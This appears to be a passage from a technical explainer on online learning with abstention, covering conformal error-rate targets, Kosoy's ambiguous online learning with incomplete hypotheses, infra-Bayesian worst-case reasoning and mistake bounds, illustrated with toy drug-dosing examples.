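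A fixed long-run error rate can be a strange goal for a learner that may abstain. Suppose every patient from now on takes dose 9, and the learner still uses the rule t = 4. It starts with a threshold of 0.5 and recommends the toxic dose to 11 patients in a row, until the threshold passes 1 and the sets contain both labels. Each abstention then lowers the threshold by 0.0025, until it drops below 1 and the learner recommends dose 9 again. That error raises the threshold by 0.0475, which is enough for 19 more abstentions. The learner then keeps recommending the toxic dose to one patient in 20 indefinitely. The update rule causes these errors because a learner that made none would be below its target error rate of 5 percent.

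With a constant step size, the chance of covering the next label keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 100 percent, even on independent data from one distribution. Shrinking the steps at a suitable rate prevents this if the scoring method converges.

The procedure also needs to know after each round whether it missed. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a learner that gets only partial feedback in an environment that may be adversarial. It measures the share of wrong answers among those the learner gives, which suits abstention better than coverage does because abstentions don't count as successes.

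### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Physics and a car's design limit how the car can move in the next second, but they don't determine what the driver will do. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) uses this example to motivate incomplete hypotheses. Such a hypothesis might limit how fast the car can accelerate without predicting whether it will. It can be exactly true even if no hypothesis in the class predicts what the driver will do.

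A setting is quasi-realizable if at least one hypothesis is true, even if it describes the world only partly. Suppose a learner wants to find a good dose of a drug, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, by trying one dose at a time. If the effect is a polynomial of degree at most d in the dose, trying any d + 1 different doses is enough to work out the whole curve. If the effect can be any function of the dose, trying one dose gives no information about the others, and no learner can be sure of finding the best one.

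In the quasi-realizable version, each hypothesis gives only a lower limit on the effect at every dose. The learner need only achieve an effect at least as large as the highest lower limit given by any true hypothesis. It can do so by finding the highest lower limit among the hypotheses not yet refuted and trying the corresponding dose. Either the effect reaches that limit, or the learner has refuted the hypothesis and can discard it.

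For a finite class without noise, this fails at most |H| − 1 times, since each failure removes a hypothesis and a true one never fails. As long as a true hypothesis survives, the learner tests a promise at least as high as that hypothesis's. The learner may end up with a dose much worse than the best one if no hypothesis describes the best dose. It also learns by trying doses that may do worse than promised, so it is unsuitable when one bad dose is fatal.

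Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed this idea into a general theory of learning and decision-making called infra-Bayesianism. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real distribution belongs to the set. The learner that failed on the fair coin had two hypotheses, that the probability of heads was 0.4 and that it was 0.6. An infra-Bayesian learner could instead have the single hypothesis that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is true of the fair coin even though it doesn't single out 0.5.

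The learner evaluates each choice by its worst case within the hypothesis. Suppose the lowest probability of heads under the hypothesis is 40%. At 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads has an expected profit of at least 10 cents, so the learner buys it. At 50 cents, the ticket could lose 10 cents on average, so the learner declines. As Kosoy describes the work on bandits and reinforcement learning, theorists also use the worst case to measure success, comparing the learner's reward with the best worst-case reward that the true hypothesis allows.

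Incomplete hypotheses partly answer the objection in *Embedded Agency* that a learner can't fully model a world that contains it. An incomplete hypothesis can be much simpler than the world, so it can be true without including a model of the learner. However, it gives a weaker guarantee. At the extreme, a hypothesis that contains every distribution is always true but guarantees nothing, because its worst case is the worst that could possibly happen.

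### Ambiguous online learning

Kosoy's 2025 paper studies a simpler version without probabilities. Each hypothesis h assigns every input a set of labels that it allows, and the environment can pick any label that the true hypothesis h\* allows. In each round, the learner sees an input x and outputs a set of labels A. It then sees the label y, and its prediction counts as correct if

$$y \in A \subseteq h^*(x)$$

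The learner can make two kinds of mistake. It is overconfident if it leaves out the label that occurs, and underconfident if it includes a label that h\* rules out. A conformal learner can be right every time by outputting all the labels, but here that counts as underconfident unless h\* allows them all.

Kosoy proves that, for a finite set of labels and up to logarithmic factors, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds is either constant, of order √N or of order N, depending on the hypothesis class. The √N case doesn't occur in ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis allows only one label per input.

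Every finite class belongs to the first group, since a learner can limit its mistakes to |H| − 1. A class that contains every function on infinitely many inputs belongs to the last group, and an adversary can force a mistake in every round.

One of Kosoy's examples belongs to the middle group. In medical terms, suppose a treatment always works for one patient and may or may not work for anyone else. Under each hypothesis, a different patient is the special one, and patients can return many times. The learner should predict "works" for the special patient and can safely predict "works or fails" for everyone else.

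If the learner predicts "works" too early, the treatment may fail. If it keeps predicting "works or fails" for the special patient, it is underconfident each time. A simple compromise is to wait until the treatment has worked m times for a patient without failing, then predict "works" for that patient until it fails. The learner then makes at most m underconfident mistakes, all on the special patient. Each overconfident mistake takes more than m rounds, so there are fewer than N/m of them in N rounds. With a million rounds and m = 1,000, the learner makes fewer than 2,000 mistakes, and Kosoy's theorem implies that no learner can guarantee fewer than 1,000.

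The middle group also appears in apple tasting, where the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1, much as one learns whether an apple is good only by biting it. Kosoy proves that one can translate any apple-tasting problem into ambiguous online learning without changing the best possible limit on mistakes.

### How far incomplete hypotheses help a learner abstain

Incomplete hypotheses let the designer build abstention into the class. For the drug that helps only at doses 4 to 7, the threshold rules failed because each one also labeled the higher doses. Suppose that under each hypothesis the drug instead starts to help at some dose, also helps at the next three, and can have either label above that. The hypothesis that starts at dose 4 is then true. A learner that follows it outputs both labels for dose 9, which amounts to abstaining and does not count as a mistake. The designer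 did not have to know that the high doses were toxic, only that the class should leave their labels open.

A learner can also avoid overconfidence completely by keeping every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and outputting every label that any of them allows. The true hypothesis is never contradicted, so the label that occurs is always among the learner's outputs. This is the rule of agreement again, but without a limit on abstentions, because incomplete hypotheses can disagree and still both allow the label that occurs. In the example of the special patient, the treatment works every time for that patient, and every hypothesis allows this, so none is eliminated. With only two patients, one special and one who never returns, the learner could predict "works or fails" for the special patient forever.

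Kosoy's mistake bounds avoid endless abstention by allowing some overconfident answers. Even with a constant bound, a fatal mistake might still occur after a million correct predictions.

These guarantees still assume that some incomplete hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis wrongly predicts that the drug helps at dose 9, the learner can fail just as the threshold learner did. Vaguer hypotheses are more likely to be true, but they let the learner give a single label on fewer inputs. Kosoy's theorems also do not cover noise, so one mislabelled case can contradict the true hypothesis. Extending them to hypotheses that predict sets of probability distributions remains an open problem, as does the case where no hypothesis in the class is true. Kosoy reports that the classical methods did not seem to work in early attempts at the second problem.
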